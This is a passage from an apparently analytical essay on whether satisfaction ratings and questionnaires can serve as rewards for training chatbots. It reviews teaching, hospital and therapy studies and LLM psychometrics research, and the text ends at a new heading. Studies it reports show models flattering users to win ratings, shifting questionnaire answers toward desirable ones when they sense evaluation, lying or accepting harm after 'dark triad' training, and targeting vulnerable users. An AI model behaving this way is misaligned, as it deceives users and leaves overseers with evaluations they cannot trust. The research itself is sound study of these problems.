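Things unrelated to teaching also affect ratings. At Bocconi, ratings were lower on cold and rainy days. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 118 German medical students into 20 groups for a course in emergency medicine and gave half the groups 500 grams of chocolate cookies. All the groups had the same teachers and course material, but students with cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations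 higher and the material 0.66 higher. Students in the same group shared a session, so the evidence is weaker than 118 independent ratings would be. But Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee had also found higher ratings when they gave out chocolate in three courses at the University of Illinois in 2007, as the blog post *a sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022) describes.

The evaluation form in the cookie experiment had 38 questions, but a small gift of cookies still improved students' view of the whole course.

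These studies show what would happen if somebody selected or trained teachers by their ratings alone. None shows that teachers changed how they taught to get better ratings, but selecting or training by ratings is closer to what a training algorithm does.

### Hospitals paid for satisfied patients

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has based a small part of its hospital payments on a survey of patients. It holds back 2% of certain payments and distributes the money according to a performance score. The survey makes up about a quarter of that score, so about 0.5% of those payments depends on what patients report.

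The survey's design addresses several of the problems that a chatbot company would face. It goes to a random sample of patients after they have left hospital. It asks for an overall rating and for how often certain things happened, such as nurses explaining things clearly. Hospitals may not encourage patients to answer in a particular way, and Medicare adjusts the scores for differences between hospitals' patients.

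Researchers agree that patients' reports contain real information about care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective treatment. Outcomes for individual patients are more disputed. In a 2012 study of about 52,000 American adults, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that the most satisfied quarter spent 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were 26% more likely to die during follow-up. Doctors who give patients whatever they ask for could cause this pattern. But very ill people may also see their doctors more often and come to value them more, and the study could adjust only for measured differences in health.

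Irene Papanicolas and colleagues reported in 2017 that patient experience in American hospitals had improved modestly, but they found no evidence that the payment scheme had caused the improvement.

The best-known complaint was that questions about pain control pushed doctors to prescribe opioids. Medicare stopped counting those questions towards payments from 2018, though it said it knew of no study linking them to prescribing. The case isn't good evidence that a satisfaction target did harm, but it shows that an agency may have to drop part of a measure because the people being judged no longer trust the incentive, regardless of the evidence.

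### Happiness as a national goal

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer are leading happiness researchers, but they argue against making happiness an official target. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), they accept that life satisfaction surveys work reasonably well for research, but think this is partly because nothing depends on the answers. Once a government promises to raise average happiness, it has a reason to manipulate the figure, as governments have done with unemployment and budget deficits. Citizens also gain a reason to answer strategically. People who want more money for their region might report being miserable, and supporters of the government might report being delighted. Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to inform public debate and the design of institutions, and leave the choice of goals to voters.

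Richard Layard and Gus O'Donnell take the opposite view in *How to Make Policy When Happiness Is the Goal* (2015). They want governments to rank policies by the happiness each produces per unit of spending, and to run thousands of controlled experiments to measure it. The experiments answer part of the objection, because a person in a trial of a new therapy has little idea how the answers will affect national policy, and false answers are equally likely in both groups unless people know which result they want. An independent statistics office can also keep ministers away from the survey.

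The disagreement is partly about how much contact the government has with survey respondents. One person who lies in a survey of 100,000 barely changes the average, and a minister can't speak privately to each respondent beforehand. But a chatbot can talk to every one of its users for weeks, so most of the safeguards that make Layard and O'Donnell's proposal plausible are missing when those users' answers determine its reward, even if an outside body sends the questionnaire.

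### What lie scales, forced choice and warnings achieve

Psychologists have spent much of the past century trying to make questionnaires harder to fake. A review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), concludes that many methods for preventing faking have practical or statistical drawbacks.

A lie scale is a set of flattering statements that are almost certainly untrue, such as a claim never to have told a lie. Someone who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating elsewhere too, so the tester can discard or lower that person's other scores. Lowering the scores can bring the average back towards its honest level, but Jill Ellingson, Paul Sackett and Leaetta Hough found in 1999 that corrected scores were a poor substitute for the scores the same people got when they answered honestly. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa had found one reason in 1983, when they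 compared people's self-descriptions with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting for social desirability usually made the two agree less. Some people who claim to be unusually good really are, so the correction makes their scores less accurate.

A lie scale could still help compare two chatbots. If users are randomly assigned to the chatbots and one group claims more impossible virtues, such as never lying, that group's chatbot has probably made people more inclined to flatter themselves. Equal scores would be only weak evidence that the chatbots don't differ in this way, because a chatbot might improve someone's view of her marriage without persuading her that she never lies.

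Forced choice reduces score inflation most. The respondent sees two or more statements that sound equally good, such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily", and has to choose the one that fits best. In 2019, Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow combined studies of such tests and found that scores rose by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations when people had a reason to fake.

The cost is that traditional scoring only compares a person's traits with one another. If a test divides a fixed number of points among k traits, the scores always add up to the same total. When the traits also have equal variances, the average correlation between them must be

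−1 / (k − 1)

With five traits, the average correlation between trait scores is −0.25, even if people who are high on one trait tend to be high on the others. Newer scoring methods recover only some information about absolute levels. Preventing inflated scores also doesn't guarantee better prediction. George (2020) tested questions that describe a situation at work and ask people to rate or rank possible responses. These questions were harder to fake than ordinary personality statements, but they predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance no better.

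The fixed total is a serious problem for a well-being reward. Suppose a questionnaire made users choose between statements about their work, health, friendships, family and leisure. A chatbot that improved all five equally would leave every score unchanged, and one that improved only friendships would lower the other four scores. Forced choice prevents a false rise in all the scores at once, but it also hides real improvement in every area, which is what the company wants to detect.

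The easiest defence is to warn applicants that the test can detect faking, or that fakers will lose their chance of the job. Stephen Dwight and John Donovan found in 2003 that warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. Birkeland and colleagues had found that applicants raised their conscientiousness scores by about twice as much, 0.45 standard deviations. In a 2005 study by Nicholas Vasilopoulos and colleagues, a warning also made personality scores more closely related to cognitive ability, possibly because applicants had to think harder about which answers were safe.

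Threatening chatbot users makes little sense because most of them aren't lying. A company could instead tell them that the chatbot may have been trying to please them and ask them to set aside any influence this had on them. That might reduce conscious loyalty to the chatbot, but users can't set aside false beliefs they don't know they have.

Another defence is to change the questions. Teachers can coach pupils on questions from earlier tests, and Carrell and West mention a proposal by Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to use entirely new ones every time. A company could similarly draw each user's items from a large pool, so that a model couldn't learn to influence the answer to one particular statement, though this wouldn't stop it from flattering users in general.

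### Where a trained model differs

The human cases support the comparison with a trained model on one important point, which is that answers shift when somebody gains from them, even on scales with excellent validation evidence. The shift can be many times larger than the effects that chatbot trials look for. The teaching studies also show that behaviour people rate highly can be worse for them later, even if nobody intends it.

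People, however, are slow to exploit a rating. *When Do Teachers Respond to Student Feedback?* (2020) reports an experiment at a large Dutch vocational school in which students rated all the teachers but only a randomly selected group saw their results. A year later, seeing the results had made no difference to teachers' ratings on average. Ratings clearly improved only for teachers who had thought much better of themselves than their students did. Teachers have habits, a syllabus and professional standards, and may decide that the students are wrong, but a training algorithm adjusts the model after every batch of scores, and the scores don't show when they should be disregarded.

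Training a language model also involves far more attempts than a teacher gets. The professors in the Air Force study had taught nearly seven classes each, on average. If a teacher tried seven random variations in style and kept the one with the highest ratings, it would typically be about 1.35 standard deviations above the average variation. The best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above it. The advantage of more attempts therefore grows slowly when picking the best of a fixed set, but each round of training starts from the behaviour that did well in the last one, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

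Mistakes do more harm at scale. A teacher who brings cookies affects one class, and other teachers may never think of doing the same, whereas a company that updates its chatbot changes every user's conversations on the same day. A bias of 0.05 standard deviations would hardly matter in one teacher's ratings, but it could determine which model millions of people use.

Some differences make the problem easier. Users gain nothing directly from a high life satisfaction score, so they have less reason to misreport than an applicant does. Unlike a university, the company can also randomly assign millions of people to different versions and read the conversations if users agree. If the new model turns out to be worse, the company can put the old one back the next day, while a university can't undo ten years of promoting the wrong professors.

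## Do the questionnaires work when the model answers about itself?

Li, Li and colleagues gave the Satisfaction with Life Scale to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2022, later extended to newer models). GPT-4 scored in the "extremely satisfied" range. It has no health, income or marriage to judge, so it is hard to see what that score measures. With a personality scale, researchers can at least compare the model's answers with its behavior.

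When a model fills in a questionnaire about itself, people judge it by its own answers, much as they would a job applicant. Its training may already have made it more likely to give answers that people like.

### Why give a model a personality test?

Testing how a model behaves is slow, especially when it uses tools over many steps or deals with several people, and developers can't test every situation. A questionnaire takes minutes, so if the answers predicted behaviour, developers could use them to choose between models or to notice when an update had changed a model.

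*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case for the practice. The researchers gave personality tests to 18 models and found that some models' scores were reliable and valid under particular prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and those with extra training in following instructions. The researchers could also shape a model's output to match a chosen personality profile. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), adds that the traits a model reports after such shaping can predict how it does on a later task.

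Part of this evidence comes from giving a model different identities in the prompt and seeing how its scores change. This shows that a scale can detect which character the model is playing, which is useful for designing characters. Developers learn less from this about how the model will treat users when it has no assigned character. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) notes that scores can also change with the wording and order of the items and with the earlier conversation. A profile measured at the start of a long conversation may therefore not last until the end.

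Researchers can average out some of this instability. Li and colleagues presented the answer options in every possible order and took three answers for each order. With five options there are 120 orders, which makes 360 answers per statement. Averaging removes the effect of option order but can't remove a bias that is the same in every order.

Such a bias may explain why their two personality questionnaires gave conflicting results. On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-4 scored 4.44 out of 5 for agreeableness, well above the American average of 3.78. On the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness (Machiavellianism), narcissism and psychopathy, it scored above the human average for the first two. People who are that agreeable usually score low on Machiavellianism. Li and colleagues think the results conflict because the Big Five statements are worded positively, and a model trained to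 be polite would tend to endorse them.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers on two questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Another tested whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. The remaining tasks measured stereotyped word associations and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

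Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3-235B, did clearly better, with 82% of its links matching.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable and estimated how well different scores predicted whether a model had received this instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (e³·⁹⁵). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (e⁰·⁰³), which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy was a clear predictor for one of three wordings of the instruction, but the factor was only about 1.4. Instructions to be self-controlled likewise changed the models' answers about self-control but had no detectable effect on the card game.

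This is good evidence that prompts can change self-descriptions without changing much else. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions were wrong, because a kind and agreeable person can keep a moral view when someone objects. The human traits may be a poor match for the ways models differ.

Contreras tested that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by building a questionnaire for models from scratch. He wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each scale had excellent internal consistency by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

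The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five qualities. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Disagreement among the raters can't explain a figure that low, because a perfect questionnaire could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the quality.

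People rated guardedness more consistently than any other quality, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, or about 0.7 after correction for noise. But with only 25 models, its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

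The answers also seem to depend on the form of the question. Contreras measured the same habits with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four possible actions. The two sets of items ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). In a human questionnaire, that would raise serious doubts about validity, and Cronbach's alpha for the direct statements would not reveal the problem.

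*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on conversations closer to everyday use. These were 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits went with which replies. The researchers calculated the probability each model gave to each reply, then ranked the traits by the average log-probability of the replies that expressed them.

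Two versions of the Big Five Inventory ranked a model's traits in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.77. Their correlations with the ranking based on fixed replies were much lower, at 0.26 for the longer version and 0.11 for the shorter one. Human participants' questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so a poor choice of replies can't be the only reason for the mismatch in models. However, because the replies are fixed, the method may miss differences that would appear when a model writes freely.

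### Does a model know more about itself than about AI in general?

A developer could skip personality traits and ask the model directly how often it would do something. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried this on 12 model configurations from six companies, with nine tests of behaviour such as cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects.

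For each test, the researchers measured how often a model misbehaved, or succeeded, under various conditions. In the test of giving up correct answers, each condition was a school or university subject. The model then predicted its own rates, and they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates. A model that gave up correct answers more often on law than on physics, and predicted this pattern, would score well even if its predictions were all too low. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions didn't show in which subjects it gives up correct answers more often.

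When models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their answers about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact questions raised it to 0.24. When models saw the same questions but were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that asking a model about itself predicts its behaviour any better than asking about AI agents in general.

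Other comparisons point the same way. The average of other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35, better than the model's own predictions. When models were given records of their own past behaviour, their predictions scored 0.19, while a separate model given the same records scored 0.28. The largest models' self-descriptions weren't detectably better than those of smaller models, although a small improvement can't be ruled out.

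In some tests, nearly all models had difficulty under the same conditions, so an accurate description of models in general was also accurate for each one. In others, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there were real differences to describe, but self-descriptions still did poorly. The models seem to have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave, and to give much the same answer whether the question is about themselves or about assistants in general.

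Asking models about themselves consistently made their predictions more flattering but added no useful information. On six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models that had only the description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.09 when they saw the exact questions. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

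### Narrower questions, and a new conversation

A reasonable objection to much of this evidence is that broad personality traits predict particular actions weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Psychologists get better predictions by asking about one action in one situation. The theory of planned behaviour, a standard theory of how intentions lead to actions, uses such questions, and its measure of intention correlates with people's behaviour at about 0.47.

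In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), many of whom had also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, gave such questions to 11 models. They asked a model whether it intended to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it was cautious. They then had it play the game in the same conversation, without telling it to act consistently.

They ran each model under 54 conditions, varying things such as the opening instructions and the randomness of the output, and checked whether its answers and behaviour varied together. The average correlation across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. It was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in the same conversations. Only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer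 than chance would produce on average, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

In the fourth task, on stereotyped associations, the correlation was −0.59: models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped answers. Psychologists find a similar reversal in some people who try hard to suppress a bias. A developer who trusted the questionnaire answers would prefer the conditions in which the model was most biased.

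A high correlation within one conversation has two possible explanations. Let d be the part of a model's tendency that comes from its training and the settings of the run, and q the part that the questions themselves create. Then, apart from random error,

answer = d + q

behaviour in the same conversation = d + q

behaviour in a new conversation = d

If d and q are independent, answers and behaviour share the variance of both d and q in the first case, but only the variance of d in the second. For example, a model may endorse a cautious policy presented in the questions and then play cautiously because the policy is still in the text it is continuing. This resembles the question-behaviour effect in people.

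Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by putting the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation between answers and behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02), so the earlier questions had been shaping the behaviour. The correlation for stereotypes was still reversed, at −0.66.

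Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive link overall. Qwen 235B, which had looked very consistent in a single conversation, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models detailed characters to play made their answers more stable from one conversation to the next, but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

Asking narrow questions therefore resolves part of the objection, at least for honesty. But a developer who gives a model a questionnaire before release wants to know how it will behave in later conversations without the questionnaire, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The results also don't contradict Contreras's, because Contreras compared different models with one another, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself under different conditions.

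### Models recognize the test

Like a person, a language model can usually infer that it is taking a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions they saw at once, since seeing more questions makes the test easier to recognize. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) note in *The Personality Trap* that the answers of several model families moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait once the models could infer that they were being evaluated.

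GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. Both shifts are larger than the ones people produced in the faking experiments. The bias seemed greater in newer models, though all the models in that study are now old.

The wording of the items makes it easy to recognize what they measure. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" almost states that it measures agreeableness. Song and colleagues asked models whether particular items measured particular traits. The models' average F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the established questionnaires but only 0.09 for the everyday requests and replies.

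They then rewrote the items to hide what each one measured. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's scores with the original Big Five items and 24% with the rewritten ones. Random labels would explain about 9%. Some of this drop may come from the rewriting itself, because concrete habits have less in common than trait words do, and people's answers to the rewritten items might also be less consistent. On a questionnaire about values, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

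Training to follow instructions may strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after such training. On the original values questionnaire, the target value explained 42% of the variation before training and 61% after, but on the rewritten version it stayed at 45%. Four models is a small sample, and the Big Five items showed no consistent pattern. If the result holds, some of the coherent "personality" that appears after training comes from skill at recognizing what an item is about.

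Models may also have memorized the questionnaires from their training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four popular scales. The models were nearly perfect at naming the trait behind each item, but a model could infer the trait from a word like "forgiving" without having been trained on the questionnaire. Filling in an item's missing key word is better evidence of memorization, and GPT-5 did this for 79% of items, compared with 39% for the average model. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model produced text no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait would be, whereas GPT-5 came much closer. The largest models were therefore probably trained on these scales, but the evidence for many smaller ones is weak.

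The same team also asked models to choose the answer that would produce a given score. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with roughly 2 for random answers. The models were instructed to do this, so the test doesn't show whether they would do it unasked. But a strong model can already produce good questionnaire answers on request, so training could reward it for those answers without any change in how it treats users.

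### Training on the items themselves

Li and colleagues tried to improve the personality of Llama-2-chat-7B, which had scored above the human average on all three traits of the Short Dark Triad. They turned Big Five questionnaire items into training examples and used Direct Preference Optimization to train the model to give answers that expressed a more positive personality. The trained model then scored better on the Short Dark Triad.

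The training used one questionnaire and the test used another, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But the researchers define psychological toxicity as the capacity to show or encourage harmful behaviour in conversation, for example by manipulating a vulnerable user. A lower Machiavellianism score is only indirect evidence that this capacity has fallen, because a model could get the same improvement by learning to answer every questionnaire as a pleasant person would.

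In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction, to give them known bad traits that safety researchers could study. They measured the models' choices as well as their answers. For training, they paired each questionnaire item on Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy with whichever extreme answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", would raise the score. They balanced the two answers so that a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing. The smallest set, for Machiavellianism, had 36 items, and the combined set had about 140.

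They trained seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, on these sets. The table gives the averages before and after training on the 36 Machiavellian items.

| Outcome | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | questionnaire | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | questionnaire | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Absence of pleasure in others' pain (1 to 5) | questionnaire | 4.64 | 2.39 |
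| Accepts harm that no greater good justifies | choice | 22% | 54% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | choice | 50% | 71% |
| Lies for its own gain (out of 3 chances) | choice | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Tells a truth that helps the other person (out of 3) | choice | 2.41 | 2.23 |

The first three outcomes come from questionnaires that weren't in the training data. Like Li and colleagues' result, they show that training a model to answer some questions differently also changes its answers to similar ones. Every model trained on a dark trait scored highest on Machiavellianism, even when the training items were about narcissism or psychopathy, so the training seems to have taught general nastiness more than any particular trait.

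The choices are better evidence about conduct, because the models were not directly trained to approve of harm in a dilemma or to lie for money. The type of training explained 65% of the variation in total Short Dark Triad scores, 39% and 52% in the two kinds of dilemma, 32% in selfish lies and only 5% in helpful honesty.

Damage from the training could explain some of these changes. The trained models had become worse at following instructions and tended to give very short answers. If they had started answering the yes-or-no questions at random, their scores would have moved towards 50%. That would fit the rise in selfish lies, from 34% to 48% of opportunities, and most of the rise in unjustified harm. It wouldn't fit the rise from 50% to 71% in accepting harm for a greater good, or the rise in Machiavellianism to 4.22, since random answers would average 3. So at least part of the change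 was in a particular direction.

All the choices were also short written answers to described situations. Picking "lie" in a described game with payoffs is closer to real behavior than agreeing that lying is useful, but it isn't the same as deceiving a user over a long conversation or misusing a tool. Lulla and colleagues did not test for those behaviors, and the trained models' habit of answering briefly would have made such tests difficult.

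### When does training on answers change conduct?

Training on questionnaire items gives the algorithm no information about how the model acts elsewhere. Any change in the model's behavior is a side effect of the parameter changes that produce the new answers, so the outcome depends on whether the same parts of the model produce both its answers and its behavior.

Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires can work when a model answers about itself. Lulla and colleagues point to research that found directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits, and to experiments in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated conversations. If a model's questionnaire answers and its replies to users both depend on the same direction, training the model on one will also change the other.

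But training may not affect conduct in the same way as it affects answers. Song and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. Questionnaire scores for prosocial traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores based on the probabilities of everyday replies rose in seven and fell in five. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour to help them predict it better. The training also changed that behaviour, so the models were then partly describing their earlier behaviour. Training on self-descriptions can evidently change a model's conduct without making it match the description.

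The effect on a model's conduct probably also depends on how closely the questions resemble that conduct. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona had almost no effect on whether models changed their moral judgements, while Lulla and colleagues found that training on statements about exploiting people had large effects on moral dilemmas. The results could differ because Han and colleagues changed the prompt and Lulla and colleagues changed the parameters. But approving of exploitation is also much closer to approving of harm than being agreeable is to changing a moral judgement after an objection. A model trained to endorse honesty in general might therefore become more honest in similar written questions but no more honest about a failed booking.

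The direction of training also matters because training pushes a model harder toward answers it rarely gives. In ordinary training on example answers, a model that gives the desired answer with probability p has a loss of −log p, and the push on that answer's score is 1 − p. If a polite model already agrees with "I am considerate" 98% of the time, training it to agree gives a push of 0.02. Training it to disagree gives a push of 0.98, which is 49 times as strong. Experiments that make models worse with a few dozen items are therefore weak evidence about whether the same number of items would make them better, since most models already give the good answers. The Llama model that Li and colleagues trained had more room to improve than recent models do.

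A model that can tell a scale item from a user's request can more easily learn to answer the scale one way and treat users another. Similarly, the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to treat vulnerable users differently from everyone else. Hiding an item's purpose, or mixing items into ordinary conversations, would make this difference harder to learn, but it would also make the items less like the scale that psychologists validated.

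An experiment could separate these possibilities by training one copy of a model on favourable answers to a scale and another on equally short answers to the same number of neutral questions. The second copy would show how much of any change comes simply from training on short answers. Researchers would then compare the two copies on a new questionnaire, on rewritten items and in long conversations that never mention personality. If only the questionnaire scores differed, the training would have changed only how the model describes itself.

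Han and colleagues suggest rewarding behaviour directly instead, for example by training a model on tasks that require it to resist pressure from a user or admit uncertainty. This avoids assuming that better questionnaire answers will lead to better conduct, but the tasks still have to represent the situations that matter.

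## Do behavioural measures and outside raters hold up better?

A life satisfaction questionnaire has a weakness as a reward, because the chatbot has been talking to the person who answers it and could sway the answers through flattery. The chatbot may never have talked to the user's friends, and flattery doesn't affect how a wristband records sleep. Ratings by other people and records of behaviour might therefore hold up better than self-reports when models are trained on them. Clinical researchers have compared such measures for decades, and a few teams have now trained models on outside ratings.

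### When the people closest to a treatment see more improvement

Trials of treatments for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) offer some of the clearest comparisons. *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents* explains that bias is a particular risk with psychological treatments, because it is hard to hide who receives them and parents often supply the main outcome. A European group of ADHD researchers therefore analysed two kinds of rating separately. An *Editorial Perspective* by members of the group describes "most proximal" ratings as those from the person closest to the treatment, typically a parent. "Probably blinded" ratings come from someone unlikely to know which children were treated, such as a teacher or an observer who watches a single session.

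In 2013, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues applied this method to more than 50 trials. Behavioural treatments, most of which trained parents, reduced symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations according to the closest raters but by only 0.02 according to probably blinded raters. *Cognitive Training for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a later review of 16 trials of exercises for skills such as memory, found a smaller gap, with an improvement of 0.37 according to the closest raters and 0.20 according to probably blinded raters.

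Parents may have seen what they hoped to see. But they also see the child at home, where much of the parent training takes effect, while teachers see only the classroom. A child could behave better at dinner and no better in a maths lesson, so some of the gap between parents' and teachers' ratings may reflect a real difference in behaviour. A chatbot trial would be ambiguous in the same way if users reported happier marriages and their colleagues noticed no change.

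Some comparisons show no such gap. In *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, blinded and unblinded raters reported similar improvements between the start of treatment and a later follow-up. After treatment ended, the blinded raters reported greater further improvement than the unblinded raters did. *Oligoantigenic Diet Improves Children’s ADHD Rating Scale Scores Reliably in Added Video-Rating* describes a small study in which three blinded raters watched videos of the children. One judged that 50% had responded to the diet, and the other two each judged that 62.5% had, as did the unblinded rater.

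In depression trials, patients' own reports can show a smaller benefit than clinicians' ratings. In 2010, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 48 trials of psychotherapy that had used both patients' questionnaires and clinicians' ratings. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations larger on the clinicians' ratings (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). The patients knew whether they had received therapy, so if that knowledge were the main source of bias, their questionnaires should have shown the larger effect. Clinicians may have guessed who had been treated, or their scales may give more weight to symptoms that therapy changes quickly. Either way, a company can't assume that an outside rater will report less improvement than the user.

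Friends and relatives have a different advantage because they see how a person behaves over months. In 2010, Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined personality ratings of 44,178 people and found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings. The accuracy of other people's ratings depended on how close the rater was to the person, especially for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability.

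A company could ask a user's friend to rate how satisfied the user seems, without telling the friend which version of the chatbot the user has. The model could still influence the friend's rating by persuading the user to describe life more cheerfully. Friends' ratings are also imprecise. Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack found in 2009 that people's ratings of their own well-being correlated at 0.42 on average with ratings of them by people who knew them. If a friend's rating moved by only 0.42 standard deviations when the user's well-being changed by one, a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would appear as 0.042. Detecting it would take about 9,100 people per group instead of 1,600.

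### Training a chatbot on therapy skills

A model can raise its score from an outside rater, at least for a while, without merely learning to fool the rater. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to practise cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people test unhelpful thoughts and change habits. The reward came from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. A rater studies a whole session and scores 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, listening and assigning homework, from 0 to 6.

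The model talked to simulated patients for five messages each, and another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the whole conversation. The reward was

R = Σ (skill score / 6) − 0.1 × (number of kinds of safety failure)

The sum covered nine skills because human raters had agreed too poorly on the other two. The four possible safety failures included not responding to a crisis. Training used 17,920 simulated conversations and cost about $700, most of it for Claude's scoring.

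Two clinicians then scored 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from 0.9 to 3.4 in the scale's own units, where 3 counts as satisfactory. Both clinicians coauthored the paper, but an outside clinician who scored ten conversations from each model found a similar gain, from 0.19 to 0.69.

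The two unrewarded skills improved too. Guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions, rose from 0.11 to 0.75, and the use of specific therapy techniques rose from 0.07 to 0.63. Both skills also improved with two patient simulators that Huang and colleagues had not used in training. This shows the model learned more than the nine items in its reward. However, Claude gave both these scores and the rewards, so they can't show whether clinicians would have seen the same improvement in those two skills.

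The scale also misses safety failures. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty, skill scores still rose to 0.53, but the model failed to address crises in 70% of conversations, according to Claude's ratings, compared with 60% before training and 10% after training with the penalty. Skill scores alone would have made both trained models look like good therapists. Even with the penalty, one extra point on any skill added more to the reward (0.17) than ignoring a crisis took away (0.1).

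These scores all measure the therapist's conduct, not the client's recovery. The patients were simulated, and Huang and colleagues say their results don't establish benefits for real ones. Among human therapists, the link between conduct and recovery is weak. Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber reviewed the evidence in 2010 and found an average correlation of 0.07 between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes, which was not statistically significant, though the correlation was larger in studies of depression. Trials usually employ trained therapists who differ little in skill, which lowers the correlation. A rise from 0.9 to 3.4 could therefore matter more than this figure suggests, but only a trial with real clients would show whether it does.

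### Experts' preferences as a reward

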